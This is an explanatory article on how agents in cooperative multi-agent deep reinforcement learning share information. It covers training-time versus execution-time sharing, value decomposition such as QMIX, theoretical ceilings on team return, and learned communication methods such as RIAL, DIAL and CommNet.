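# Communication between agents in cooperative deep reinforcement learning: how it is learned, and whether it helps in training, in use or both

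## What does it mean for learning agents to share information?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. They might steer cars through a junction, fly drones or route traffic in a network. All of them receive the same reward, and in deep MARL a neural network produces each agent's behaviour. Agents can share information by sending one another messages, learning from a central network that takes in all of their observations, or pooling their experience and network weights. They can do this during training, when the networks change, or later during execution, when the finished agents act. The difference matters because a team usually trains in a simulator, where any part of the program can read any information, but may then have to work where communication is slow, costly or impossible.

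### A single learning agent

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a basic loop in which an agent receives an observation from its environment, updates its internal state and picks an action using its policy, a rule that maps what the agent knows to an action or to probabilities over actions. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. A single observation often leaves out something that matters. The agent then needs its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode (one run of the task, such as one game). In practice, a recurrent neural network compresses this history into a memory that it carries from step to step.

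The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a team that shares one reward, this sum is the team return. A value function estimates it in advance: $V(h)$ is the return to expect from history $h$ onward, and $Q(h,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$. An agent with an accurate $Q$ needs no separate policy, because it can simply take the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, repeatedly moves $Q(h,a)$ toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

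Actor-critic methods keep two networks instead. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value, and training compares that estimate with what happened next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$$

A positive $\delta$ means the action turned out better than the critic's estimate, and the update makes the actor more likely to choose it again. The critic does not choose actions, so developers can delete it after training. It can therefore use information that the actor will never have.

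### A team whose members see different things

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as the tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents and $S$ is the set of world states, with a probability distribution over the starting state. $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. $T$ gives the probability that a joint action, one action per agent, moves the world from one state to another, and $R$ gives the single reward the team receives for that joint action. $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

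A solution gives each agent $i$ a decentralized policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, a rule for choosing its action using only its own history. The best solution is the set of policies with the highest expected team return.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turns small fights in the strategy game StarCraft II into a benchmark called SMAC. In one of them, five marines, each controlled by its own agent, face six marines controlled by the game's built-in AI. A marine can move, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a range of 6. The shared reward rises with damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory. The state covers every unit on the map, including its position and health, but a marine observes only the units within a radius of 9, and receives the distance, relative position, health and type of each. A marine cannot tell whether a missing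 teammate has died or moved out of sight, since the teammate vanishes from its observation in both cases.

The tuple contains no channel for messages. A marine that spots an enemy can convey this only through its own movements, and only to teammates close enough to see them.

If every agent observed the full state, most of the difficulty would go away. As Amato points out, one could then solve the task as a single-agent problem over joint actions, and each agent could work out the team's plan and carry out its own part. The search is much larger when agents have only partial views, because a policy must assign an action to every observation history an agent might have. In a task with two actions, two possible observations and four steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation histories, which gives it $2^{15}$, or 32,768, deterministic policies. Two such agents have more than a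 billion combinations of policies.

### The two difficulties that sharing is meant to ease

Partial observability is the more obvious difficulty. When two states look identical to an agent but call for different actions, even a perfect policy will sometimes choose wrongly. Memory helps if the agent saw the missing fact earlier, but not if only a teammate has seen it. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, give a useful test for when hidden information makes a task a team problem. One agent must observe something relevant to another agent's present or future choice that the other agent does not know and cannot infer from its own observation. When this condition fails, messages add little at execution.

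The other difficulty, non-stationarity, arises because several agents learn at once. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the same action in the same situation always produces the same distribution of results. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how this assumption fails. Paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but once the opponent's policy changes, the best reply changes too, even though the rules do not. This also happens among teammates, because each agent's teammates are part of its environment and their behaviour can change whenever their networks are updated.

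A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agent's actions earned it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources on a grid. One agent sees a resource and walks away from it just as the other picks one up elsewhere. The team reward goes up, so training makes the first agent more likely to repeat its mistake.

Non-stationarity ends when training stops, because each teammate then follows a fixed policy, but partial observability lasts as long as the agents act. Information that serves only to stabilize learning can therefore, in principle, be dropped after training without hurting performance. Information about what a teammate currently sees is harder to replace. This distinction is less clear in systems that keep learning after deployment, because they train and act at the same time.

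Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, present messages as a remedy for both difficulties because agents can send their observations, intentions or experience. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar case, but also calls centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) the most common approach. Under CTDE, training may use any information, while each trained agent acts only on its own history.

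### Value decomposition and QMIX

CTDE has two main forms. In one, a central critic estimates the team return from the state and the actions of all agents, while each actor takes only its own history as input. MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO, three widely used algorithms, work this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the critic is not used at execution.

The other form, value decomposition, starts from Q-learning. The two simple ways of applying Q-learning to a team both have problems. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns its own $Q_i$ and treats its teammates as part of the environment, which leaves it fully exposed to non-stationarity. Alternatively, the team can learn one value for the joint action. But five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and an agent that knows only its own history can't use a value for the whole combination to choose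 its own action.

Value decomposition learns the joint value as a combination of per-agent values. Value decomposition networks (VDN) use a plain sum, $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that a sum is stricter than necessary. It is enough that the team value never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

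If this holds, each agent can pick the action that maximizes its own $Q_i$, and the resulting joint action maximizes $Q_{tot}$. For the five agents above, that takes 50 comparisons instead of 100,000.

QMIX enforces the condition through its architecture. Each agent has a recurrent network that outputs $Q_i$ from the agent's own history. A mixing network then combines these outputs into $Q_{tot}$, using only non-negative weights. Other small networks compute those weights from the full state, so the importance of each agent can vary with the situation. Training moves $Q_{tot}$ toward the reward plus the discounted best value at the next step, and the error passes back through the mixing network into each agent's network. The agents don't use the mixing network at execution, so they don't need the full state then.

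Rashid and colleagues use a small two-agent game to show QMIX's advantage over summing the agents' values. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe payoff table and a risky one. Every pair of actions in the safe table gives a reward of 7. In the risky table the reward is 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. No sum can fit the risky table, because a sum that matches 0, 1 and 1 must give 2 where the true reward is 8. VDN, which uses a sum, estimated the best risky reward at 6.51, so agents that follow it choose the safe table and get 7. QMIX can represent the risky table, and its agents get 8. On StarCraft II battles, QMIX also learned faster than VDN and independent Q-learning and reached better results. Performance became less consistent across tasks when Rashid and colleagues removed the state or the non-linear mixing, which is some evidence that the extra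 information in training contributed.

The monotonicity condition limits which team values QMIX can represent. Suppose two agents earn 1 for choosing the same door and 0 for choosing different doors. Each agent's better choice then depends on which door the other chooses. A monotonic mixture has to rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever the teammate does, so it cannot fit both cases. Several successors try to loosen this restriction. Weighted QMIX gives more weight in training to joint actions that may be optimal, and QPLEX can in principle represent any team value for which the agents' separate best choices together make the best joint choice. *SACHI* (2026) keeps QMIX as a base and adds an exchange of information between agents before the networks compute their individual values.

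### What agents share, and when

The methods so far involve different kinds of sharing, so it helps to ask what each one passes between agents and whether it does so in training, in use or both.

Agents can share information in four ways. A critic or mixing network can receive all agents' observations, or the state itself. A policy can receive messages, which are vectors or symbols that another agent's network produces. Agents can learn from one another's experience, the recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards. They can also share network weights, so that a single network trains on the whole team's data. Agents with identical weights can still behave differently, because their histories differ and because developers often add an identifying number to each agent's input. Agents share weights and experience during training, and this does not require them to communicate at execution,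 when each runs its own copy of the network.

Messages are hard to classify because agents can use them in training or in execution. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* introduces CommNet, which gives each agent the average of the other agents' internal vectors. The agents still need that average when they act after training. *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (2023) proposes a network that uses other agents' information in training but keeps only the part that processes each agent's own input at execution.

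| Approach | Shared in training | Shared in execution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Nothing | Nothing | Independent Q-learning |
| CTDE | State, or all agents' histories and actions, through a critic or mixing network; often weights and experience as well | Nothing | QMIX, MAPPO |
| Training-only communication | Messages between policies | Nothing | The method in *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* |
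| Communicating policies | Messages between policies, sometimes with a central critic too | Messages between policies | CommNet |

Researchers do not make these distinctions consistently. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and counts as CTDE any use of information in training that is unavailable at execution, which would include training-only communication and shared weights. Independent learners in published experiments often share weights too, so by that standard they are not fully independent. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, list CommNet among the early CTDE approaches, whereas Rashid and colleagues place it with the methods that need communication during execution. Rashid and colleagues are right under the strict definition of CTDE, in which each agent acts on its own history alone, because a CommNet agent cut off from its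 teammates lacks part of its input.

### The usual test environments

Most of the experiments use a few simulated tasks, which may or may not require agents to exchange messages.

SMAC consists of 14 StarCraft II battles like the one with the marines, with one agent per unit. Its successor, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions in every episode, so that agents cannot win by repeating a memorized sequence of moves. *Google Research Football* (2019) introduced a physics-based 3D football simulation in which agents control players in short drills or full matches. In Traffic Junction, which appears in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), cars with a very short range of vision must cross a grid of roads without colliding; the hard version in *MUTE* (2026) has 20 cars on an 18 × 18 grid. The particle environments are small tasks, many of them about communication,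 in which agents are moving points that interact with one another.

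## What can sharing information achieve in principle?

Whether a task requires messages depends only on the task, and for small tasks one can work it out without training any agents. Two single-step games illustrate this. The theory that generalizes them comes from papers first published between 2000 and 2008, though their online editions carry later dates.

### The coin game and the button game

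In the coin game, agent 1 sees the result of a fair coin toss and agent 2, which does not, must name it. The team earns 1 if agent 2 is right and 0 otherwise. If agent 2 answers "heads" with probability $p$, its chance of being right is

$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever $p$ is. Nothing that happens in training changes this. A central critic that sees the coin can learn the exact value of each answer, but agent 2 has the same empty history however the coin lands, so the critic pushes its policy toward heads in half the episodes and toward tails in the other half. Agents that exchange messages in training can score 1 there, and they fall back to 0.5 as soon as the messages stop. With one bit from agent 1 at execution the best score is 1, provided the agents have settled in training which bit means heads.

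In the button game, two agents each press A or B without seeing the other's choice, and the team earns 1 if they match, as in the earlier two-door example. Agents that press at random match half the time, while agents that have learned always to press A score 1 without any message at execution. Even independent learners can find such a convention. If agent 1 presses A with probability $q$, agent 2 earns $q$ on average by pressing A and $1-q$ by pressing B, so once one agent presses A more than half the time, A is the better choice for the other. The convention works only between agents that share it, so an agent from a training run that settled on A scores 0 with a partner from a run that settled on B.

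In the coin game, agent 2 lacks a fact that is drawn at random in each episode. In the button game, each agent lacks only its teammate's plan, which is the same in every episode, so training can supply it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, build their model on this contrast. As under CTDE, their agents share everything beforehand and face limits only when they act.

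Agents can also coordinate on new facts without messages if they all observe those facts. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two robots agree in advance to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it does not. A clock that every agent can read would also work. Actions can carry information too. If agent 2 could watch agent 1 step left for heads and right for tails before answering, the pair would score 1 in the coin game without a message channel.

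### Three ceilings on the team return

For any Dec-POMDP, let $V_{own}$ be the highest expected team return that decentralized policies can reach. Let $V_{joint}$ be the highest return for a single controller that chooses the joint action from the joint history, meaning the histories of all agents together, and $V_{state}$ the highest return for a controller that sees the full state. Then

$$V_{own} \le V_{joint} \le V_{state}$$

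The left inequality holds because a controller with the joint history can reproduce any set of decentralized policies by choosing each agent's action from that agent's history alone. It can therefore achieve any return that decentralized policies can, and it may achieve a higher one.

The right-hand inequality takes one more step, because a controller that sees the state does not receive the agents' observations. The Dec-POMDP gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the state and the last joint action, so the controller can sample observations with those probabilities and feed them to any policy that acts on the joint history. States, actions and rewards then have the same distribution as under the original policy, so the expected return is the same.

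The games show that either inequality can be strict. In the last row of the table, agent 1 sees the coin through a sensor that is right 85% of the time.

| Game | $V_{own}$ | $V_{joint}$ | $V_{state}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin game | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin game with a faulty sensor | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |

Messages at execution can raise a team's value from $V_{own}$ to at most $V_{joint}$. For example, if no marine can see an enemy, messages between the marines cannot reveal it.

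Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, give a small example of the gap between $V_{own}$ and $V_{joint}$. Two agents each receive one of two observations, giving four equally likely combinations. A controller that knows both observations can choose the best joint action for each combination, with values of 2.0, 4.0, 4.4 and 2.0, an average of 3.1. Agents that know only their own observations can get at most 2.0, 3.6, 4.4 and 1.0, an average of 2.75. The gap arises because agent 2 should switch to its other action in the fourth combination, but it receives the same observation in the second, where switching would greatly reduce the value.

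Oliehoek and colleagues also prove that there is a further ceiling between $V_{own}$ and $V_{joint}$, which is the best return when every agent learns the others' observations one step late. They used the ceilings to speed up an exact search for the best decentralized policies, which can discard any partial plan whose ceiling is below the return of a complete plan already found. Their test problem, Dec-Tiger, has two agents facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Each agent can listen, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Pooling these sounds still leaves uncertainty, since two agents that hear the same side are about 97% likely to be right, and two that disagree have learned nothing. With four time steps, the search took about five days with the full-state ceiling, 99 minutes with the joint-history ceiling and 53 minutes with the one-step-delay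 ceiling, because the looser ceilings were too high to rule out many plans.

### What sharing in training can add

$V_{own}$, the best value decentralized policies can reach, depends only on the task's transitions, observations and rewards. A central critic, shared weights, pooled experience and messages that stop before execution are all ways to search for good decentralized policies, and none of them adds new policies to the set being searched. Sharing that ends with training can therefore help learning get closer to $V_{own}$ but cannot raise it.

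A shared stream of random numbers would not raise the best achievable return either. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP with finitely many steps, actions and observations has an optimal set of policies that uses no randomness. This is because a team that chooses among several plans with a common random draw earns the average of their returns, which is never more than the return of the best plan.

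Training that brings agents closer to their ceiling can still help a great deal. Agents that press buttons at random earn half of the possible score, and training that settles a convention doubles it. A team with messages may therefore outscore a team without them either because the messages carry something the agents need when they act, or because the team without messages has learned badly and scores far below its own ceiling. The second can happen even in tasks that seem to need messages. Hallway was one such task, and agents later solved it without any messages at execution. Training can't always make up for missing information, though. A student that copies a teacher able to see the coin still scores 0.5 if it can't see the coin itself, and the lost half point is its imitation gap.

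### Why the best decentralized policies are hard to find

How far learning falls short depends partly on how hard it is to search for good policies. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies the problem of deciding whether any policies reach a set target on average, given a complete description of the task and the number of steps.

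The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in their size, PSPACE those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and NEXP those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it. The question is P-complete for one agent that sees the state and PSPACE-complete for one agent with partial observations. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with separate partial observations. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method can solve every such multi-agent task, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. These results assume fewer time steps than states. With an unlimited number of steps, the multi-agent question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

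Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a large square grid when only certain types may sit next to each other. In the team task, the environment picks two cells of the grid at random and reveals one to each agent bit by bit. Each agent must then name a tile for its cell. The reward is 0 if the two answers could belong to one valid tiling and −1 if they could not. Agents given the same cell, for instance, must name the same tile. Neither agent knows which cell the other received, so the team can be sure of a 0 only if both have memorized the same valid tiling of the whole grid. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the task lasts only about 40 steps, but each policy has to cover more than a million cells. Communication would remove this difficulty, because agents that could tell each other their cells would need only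 two tiles that fit together.

The centralized planner in this result is given the whole task and designs all the policies together. Complete sharing during training therefore does not remove the difficulty, which comes from requiring each agent to act only on its own history. Goldman and Zilberstein report that even finding an approximately optimal solution is just as hard.

These are worst cases, and structure in the task can make them easier. Problems in which the team's combined observations reveal the state, known as Dec-MDPs, are still NEXP-complete. Bernstein and colleagues showed this for three agents, and Bernstein, Givan and colleagues extended the result to two in the 2002 journal version of the paper. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that the problem becomes NP-complete if, in addition, no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations. An agent then needs to remember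 only its current situation and the time, instead of its whole history.

### Free messages

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, examined the effect of sending messages during execution. At each time step in their model, the agents first observe and send messages, then update what they know and act. The central results assume that sending messages carries no penalty, and that messages arrive at once and without error and can carry a full observation. They also assume that every agent remembers everything and knows that all the others have received each message.

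Under these assumptions, sending one's complete observation at every step is at least as good as any other use of the channel. The proof is a simulation like the ones behind the three ceilings. An agent that has everyone's observations can work out what its teammates would have sent under any other scheme, and act as it would have acted after receiving those messages.

Once all agents share everything, they have identical histories, and the team is equivalent to one agent that receives the joint observation and chooses the joint action. It can reach $V_{joint}$, and the planning problem becomes easier as well:

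| What the agents observe | Messages impossible or costly | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P |
| Only the combined observations reveal the state | NEXP | P |
| Even the combined observations leave something hidden | NEXP | PSPACE |
| No agent observes anything | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows, because agents that all see everything, or all see nothing, have nothing to tell one another. The table does not rank teams by how well they perform. As Pynadath and Tambe point out, removing every sensor makes planning easier, from NEXP to NP, but one would expect the return to fall. The entries marked P mean only that the time is polynomial in the number of states, which may itself be enormous.

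### Messages that cost something, arrive late or get lost

Real messages use bandwidth and energy and may reveal information to a competitor. If sending the bit in the coin game lowers the return by $c$, the return is $1-c$ with the bit and 0.5 without it, so agent 1 should send it only if $c$ is below 0.5. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, agent 2 can score 0.9 by always answering "heads", so the bit raises the return by only 0.1 before $c$ is subtracted.

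Goldman and Zilberstein add to the Dec-POMDP a set of possible messages and a penalty for sending each one, with no penalty for silence. Each agent then has two policies, one for acting and one for deciding what to send. They assume that messages arrive at once and that whenever one agent starts an exchange, all agents take part and the team incurs a single penalty. If every message carries the same penalty and the agents' combined observations reveal the state, sending the latest observation is as good as any alternative, since there is nothing more to tell and telling less would not reduce the penalty. When penalties differ, a robot might do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or only its distance from a landmark that both robots know.

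With costs, the agents must also decide when to speak, and in the worst case planning is as hard as it is without messages. The reason is simple: a price can be so high that the best plan is never to send anything, so the problem with costs contains the problem without messages. Designers therefore use simpler rules. In STEAM, a teamwork system that Pynadath and Tambe analyse, an agent that sees the team reach its goal announces it if

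$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the teammates will not notice, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the resulting confusion and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. With $\tau = 0.5$ for a wrong guess and $C_{mt} = 1$, this is the rule for the coin game. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM sent unnecessary messages in many kinds of task. Their own, more exact test weighs every possible sequence of states and observations, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, take another practical route and split the task into temporary single-agent problems, which the agents work on separately between exchanges.

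Longer delays in communication can gradually lower the best return a team can achieve. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best return with a delay of $k$ steps is at least as high as with a delay of $k+1$, since a team can always wait one more step before using what it has received. If the delay is as long as the episode, the best return is $V_{own}$. How much a short delay lowers the return depends on the task. In the coin game, a message that arrives one step late is useless.

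If the channel loses the bit with probability $\ell$, agent 2 has to guess when that happens, and the best score is $1 - \ell/2$. Losses do more damage when agents must act together, because the sender no longer knows what its teammate knows. The message becomes another unreliable observation, the agents' histories differ again, and Pynadath and Tambe's reduction to a single agent no longer applies.

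A channel can also be too narrow. If agent 1 sees a four-sided die instead of a coin, agent 2 scores 0.25 on average without a message and 1 with a two-bit message. With a one-bit message, agent 2 can name at most two of the four faces correctly, so its best average score is 0.5.

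## How can agents learn what to say?

In the coin and die games, both agents already know what each message means. A designer can fix the meanings in advance, for example by having robots broadcast their coordinates in an agreed format. In deep MARL, agents more often start with a channel whose messages have no set meaning, and they have to learn the meanings together with the behaviour that depends on them. Researchers had earlier tried this on small tasks with lookup tables and evolutionary search. Two papers from May 2016 used deep networks, and much of the later work on learned messages builds on them. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) proposed two methods, RIAL and DIAL, and *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* introduced CommNet.

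### RIAL: a message as an extra action

In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent picks an ordinary action, such as a move, and one message from a fixed list at every time step. Its teammates receive the message at the next step. The agent learns both choices through Q-learning with a recurrent network. RIAL values actions and messages separately because valuing every pair would require one output per pair. With 5 actions and 16 messages, this takes 21 outputs instead of 80.

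Agents learn which messages to send only from the team reward. If an agent sends message 3 and the team then does well, training raises the value of message 3 in that situation. The agent never finds out whether its teammate understood the message, or whether a different one would have worked better. Foerster and colleagues also had to switch off experience replay, the usual practice of training on stored episodes, because the teammates' behaviour had changed since those episodes were recorded.

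### DIAL: sending the error back to the sender

During training in differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender's message is a real number that goes straight from its network into the receiver's. When the receiver makes an error, backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how each weight in a network contributed to an error) continues through the message into the sender's weights.

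A small example shows the calculation. The sender sees $x = 1$ and sends $m = wx$ with weight $w = 0.5$, so the message is 0.5. The receiver multiplies the message by 0.8 and estimates 0.4. The correct value is 1, and the loss is the squared error, $(0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. By the chain rule, the gradient on the sender's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2(0.4 - 1) \times 0.8 \times 1 = -0.96$$

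The factor $2(0.4-1)$ is the effect of the receiver's estimate on the loss, 0.8 is the effect of the message on the estimate, and 1 is the effect of the weight on the message. Their product is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the loss. One step of size 0.1 moves the weight to $0.5 + 0.096 = 0.596$. The next estimate is then 0.477, and the loss falls to 0.274. Under RIAL the sender would learn only that a message of 0.5 led to a loss of 0.36, and it would have to try other messages to find out whether to raise or lower the value.

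In DIAL, the loss is the receiver's Q-learning error, and the gradient also includes a message's effect on errors at later steps. An agent can therefore learn to send better messages from a reward that arrives long after the message was sent.

The tasks allow only bits at execution, while training uses real numbers. DIAL bridges the gap with a noisy channel. If $m$ is the sender's output, the receiver gets

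$$\hat{m} = \text{sigmoid}(m + n) \text{ in training}, \qquad \hat{m} = 1 \text{ if } m > 0 \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise, at execution}$$

where $n$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 2$, the noise pushes an output of 1 to the wrong side of zero 31% of the time, but an output of 6 only about 0.1% of the time. The sender therefore learns to produce large positive or negative outputs, which the sigmoid turns into values close to 1 or 0. Rounding them at execution then changes little.

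If no noise is added to messages during training, a network can encode extra information in their decimals, which is lost when each message is rounded to a bit. Foerster and colleagues measured this loss in a game where agents must report a digit from 0 to 9. With weak noise ($\sigma = 0.5$) and a single one-bit message, the score after rounding was about 70% of the training score. With four messages, enough to encode all ten digits in bits alone, rounding did not lower the score.

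Foerster and colleagues describe DIAL as centralized learning with decentralized execution, but its agents still need their teammates' messages when they act, as CommNet's agents do.

### The switch riddle and the digit games

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods against a no-communication baseline with shared weights. In the switch riddle, a warden brings one randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, may flip it, and may announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The reward is 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody makes one. The switch acts as a one-bit message to the next visitor. An episode lasts 6 days with three prisoners and 10 days with four. In the four-prisoner version, each prisoner has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible policies.

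Agents without the switch can still do fairly well, because they can count days. After six days the chance that all three prisoners have visited is 74%, so announcing on the last day earns 0.48 on average, against 0.74 for a team that always knows who has visited. With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both reached the best possible result within 5,000 episodes, with or without shared weights, and clearly beat the baseline. DIAL with shared weights was the fastest. It found a simple code in which, from the third day on, the position of the switch showed the visitor whether one or two prisoners had been there. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights again did best, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than the agents without a switch.

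The gap between DIAL and RIAL was wider in the digit games. In one, two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name their partner's digit at the fifth step, after four one-bit messages. The team gets 0.5 for each correct answer, so guessing earns 0.1 on average. DIAL learned a binary code that spread the digit over the four messages and reached the best possible score, while RIAL failed to learn.

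In the other game, the digits are red or green and each agent can send only one bit. An agent gains 2 points from knowing whether its partner's digit is odd or even, and 1 from knowing the digit's colour. Agents that know neither earn 0 on average, and the no-communication baseline stayed at that level. DIAL did far better than RIAL, which kept switching between inferior codes. As in the coin game, agents need messages to do well in either digit game, so the informative comparison is between RIAL and DIAL. They have the same channel at execution and differ only in how agents learn what to send.

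### CommNet: averaging what teammates have computed

CommNet drops the restriction to bits. Its agents exchange their hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. An encoder first turns agent $j$'s observation into a hidden vector $h_j^0$. The agents then go through several rounds in which each one updates its vector and receives the average of the others:

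$$h_j^{i+1} = f^i(h_j^i, c_j^i), \qquad c_j^{i+1} = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{j' \ne j} h_{j'}^{i+1}$$

Here $J$ is the number of agents, $c_j^i$ is the average that agent $j$ receives, and $f^i$ is a small network that all agents share. After the last round, a decoder turns each agent's vector into probabilities over its actions. The incoming average starts at zero, so a two-round CommNet passes information between agents once before they act. A third round would let an agent learn how its teammates' vectors changed after the first exchange. Recurrent versions run one round per time step instead.

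All these operations are differentiable, so the whole team trains as one large network, with errors passing back through the averages as they do through DIAL's channel. Averaging also lets agents join or leave during an episode, since the average has the same size regardless of the number of teammates.

The simplest test draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each must pull one of five levers while knowing only its own identity number. The score is the share of levers that at least one agent pulls. CommNet scored 0.94 when it learned from reward and 0.99 when it trained on correct answers, while agents without messages scored 0.59. Agents that pull levers at random would score 0.67, so the agents without messages did worse than chance. A fair estimate of what the messages added is therefore about 0.3 rather than 0.4.

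The table shows results, averaged over five training runs, for Traffic Junction and a combat task in which five agents fight five scripted bots. "Learned symbols" are discrete messages that agents learn from reward, much as in RIAL.

| Task | No messages | Learned symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One junction, up to 10 cars: episodes with a collision | 9.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Four junctions, up to 20 cars: episodes with a collision | 26.9% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
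| Combat: episodes won | 44.3% | 46.4% | 49.5% |

The result for the single junction is convincing. The four-junction scores vary by about 6 points between runs and CommNet's combat score by almost 13, so those gains are uncertain. In the combat task, a single network that read every agent's observation and chose every agent's action could in principle have performed best, but it won fewer than 20% of its battles and did worse than agents without messages.

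Averaging discards information. If two teammates send 1 and −1, the result is 0, as if both had sent nothing. An agent can't tell from the average who sent what, and with 19 teammates a single warning arrives at about a twentieth of its strength. A network can partly compensate by using different entries of the vector for different facts, but the size of the vector limits this. In the junction task, many of the learned messages were close to zero, perhaps because messages obscure one another when all agents send them at once. Restricting the average to nearby cars hardly changed the results on four junctions (21.1% against 22.5%).

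*Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-Driven Communication* (Pesce and Montana, 2019) avoids averaging messages by giving agents a shared memory, which each agent reads before acting and then updates. Other later methods weight messages by relevance or let agents stay silent. Adding a second round of communication can also reduce efficiency. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it made messages more focused but lowered a measure of task performance relative to communication by 29% for CommNet and by about half for GA-Comm, a later method.

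### Why reward alone often fails

The coin game shows why RIAL struggles. Suppose agent 1 sends a 1 with probability $0.5 + a$ after heads and $0.5 - a$ after tails. Agent 2 answers "heads" with probability $0.5 + b$ after a 1 and $0.5 - b$ after a 0. The chance of a correct answer is then

$$0.5 + 2ab$$

The number $a$ measures how far the message depends on the coin, and $b$ how far the answer depends on the message. A perfect code has both at 0.5. The benefit of increasing either number is proportional to the other, so agent 1 gains nothing by making its messages informative if agent 2 ignores them, and agent 2 gains nothing by listening if the messages are random. When both numbers are 0.05, the expected score is 0.505, which is 0.005 better than guessing, and it takes about 10,000 episodes for the random variation in the average score to shrink to that size.

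In some tasks, ignoring the channel is the right choice. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, agent 2 does best by always answering "heads" until agent 1's messages are correct more than 90% of the time. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) makes this point more generally, and adds that entropy bonuses, which reward random behaviour to encourage exploration, make the problem worse by pushing the sender's messages toward randomness.

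Gradients through the channel give the sender a stronger signal. Foerster and colleagues explain this with a game in which agents 1 and 2 each see a random bit, agent 2 acts, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the two bits and the action. Until the agents share a code, every action earns 0 on average, so every message also has an average value of 0 and RIAL has nothing to learn from. In DIAL, the gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did in that episode. It raises the message for one value of agent 1's bit and lowers it for the other, so the updates do not cancel. This works only if the receiver's network responds to the message. In the worked example, the sender's gradient would have been 0 if the receiver's weight had been 0 instead of 0.8.

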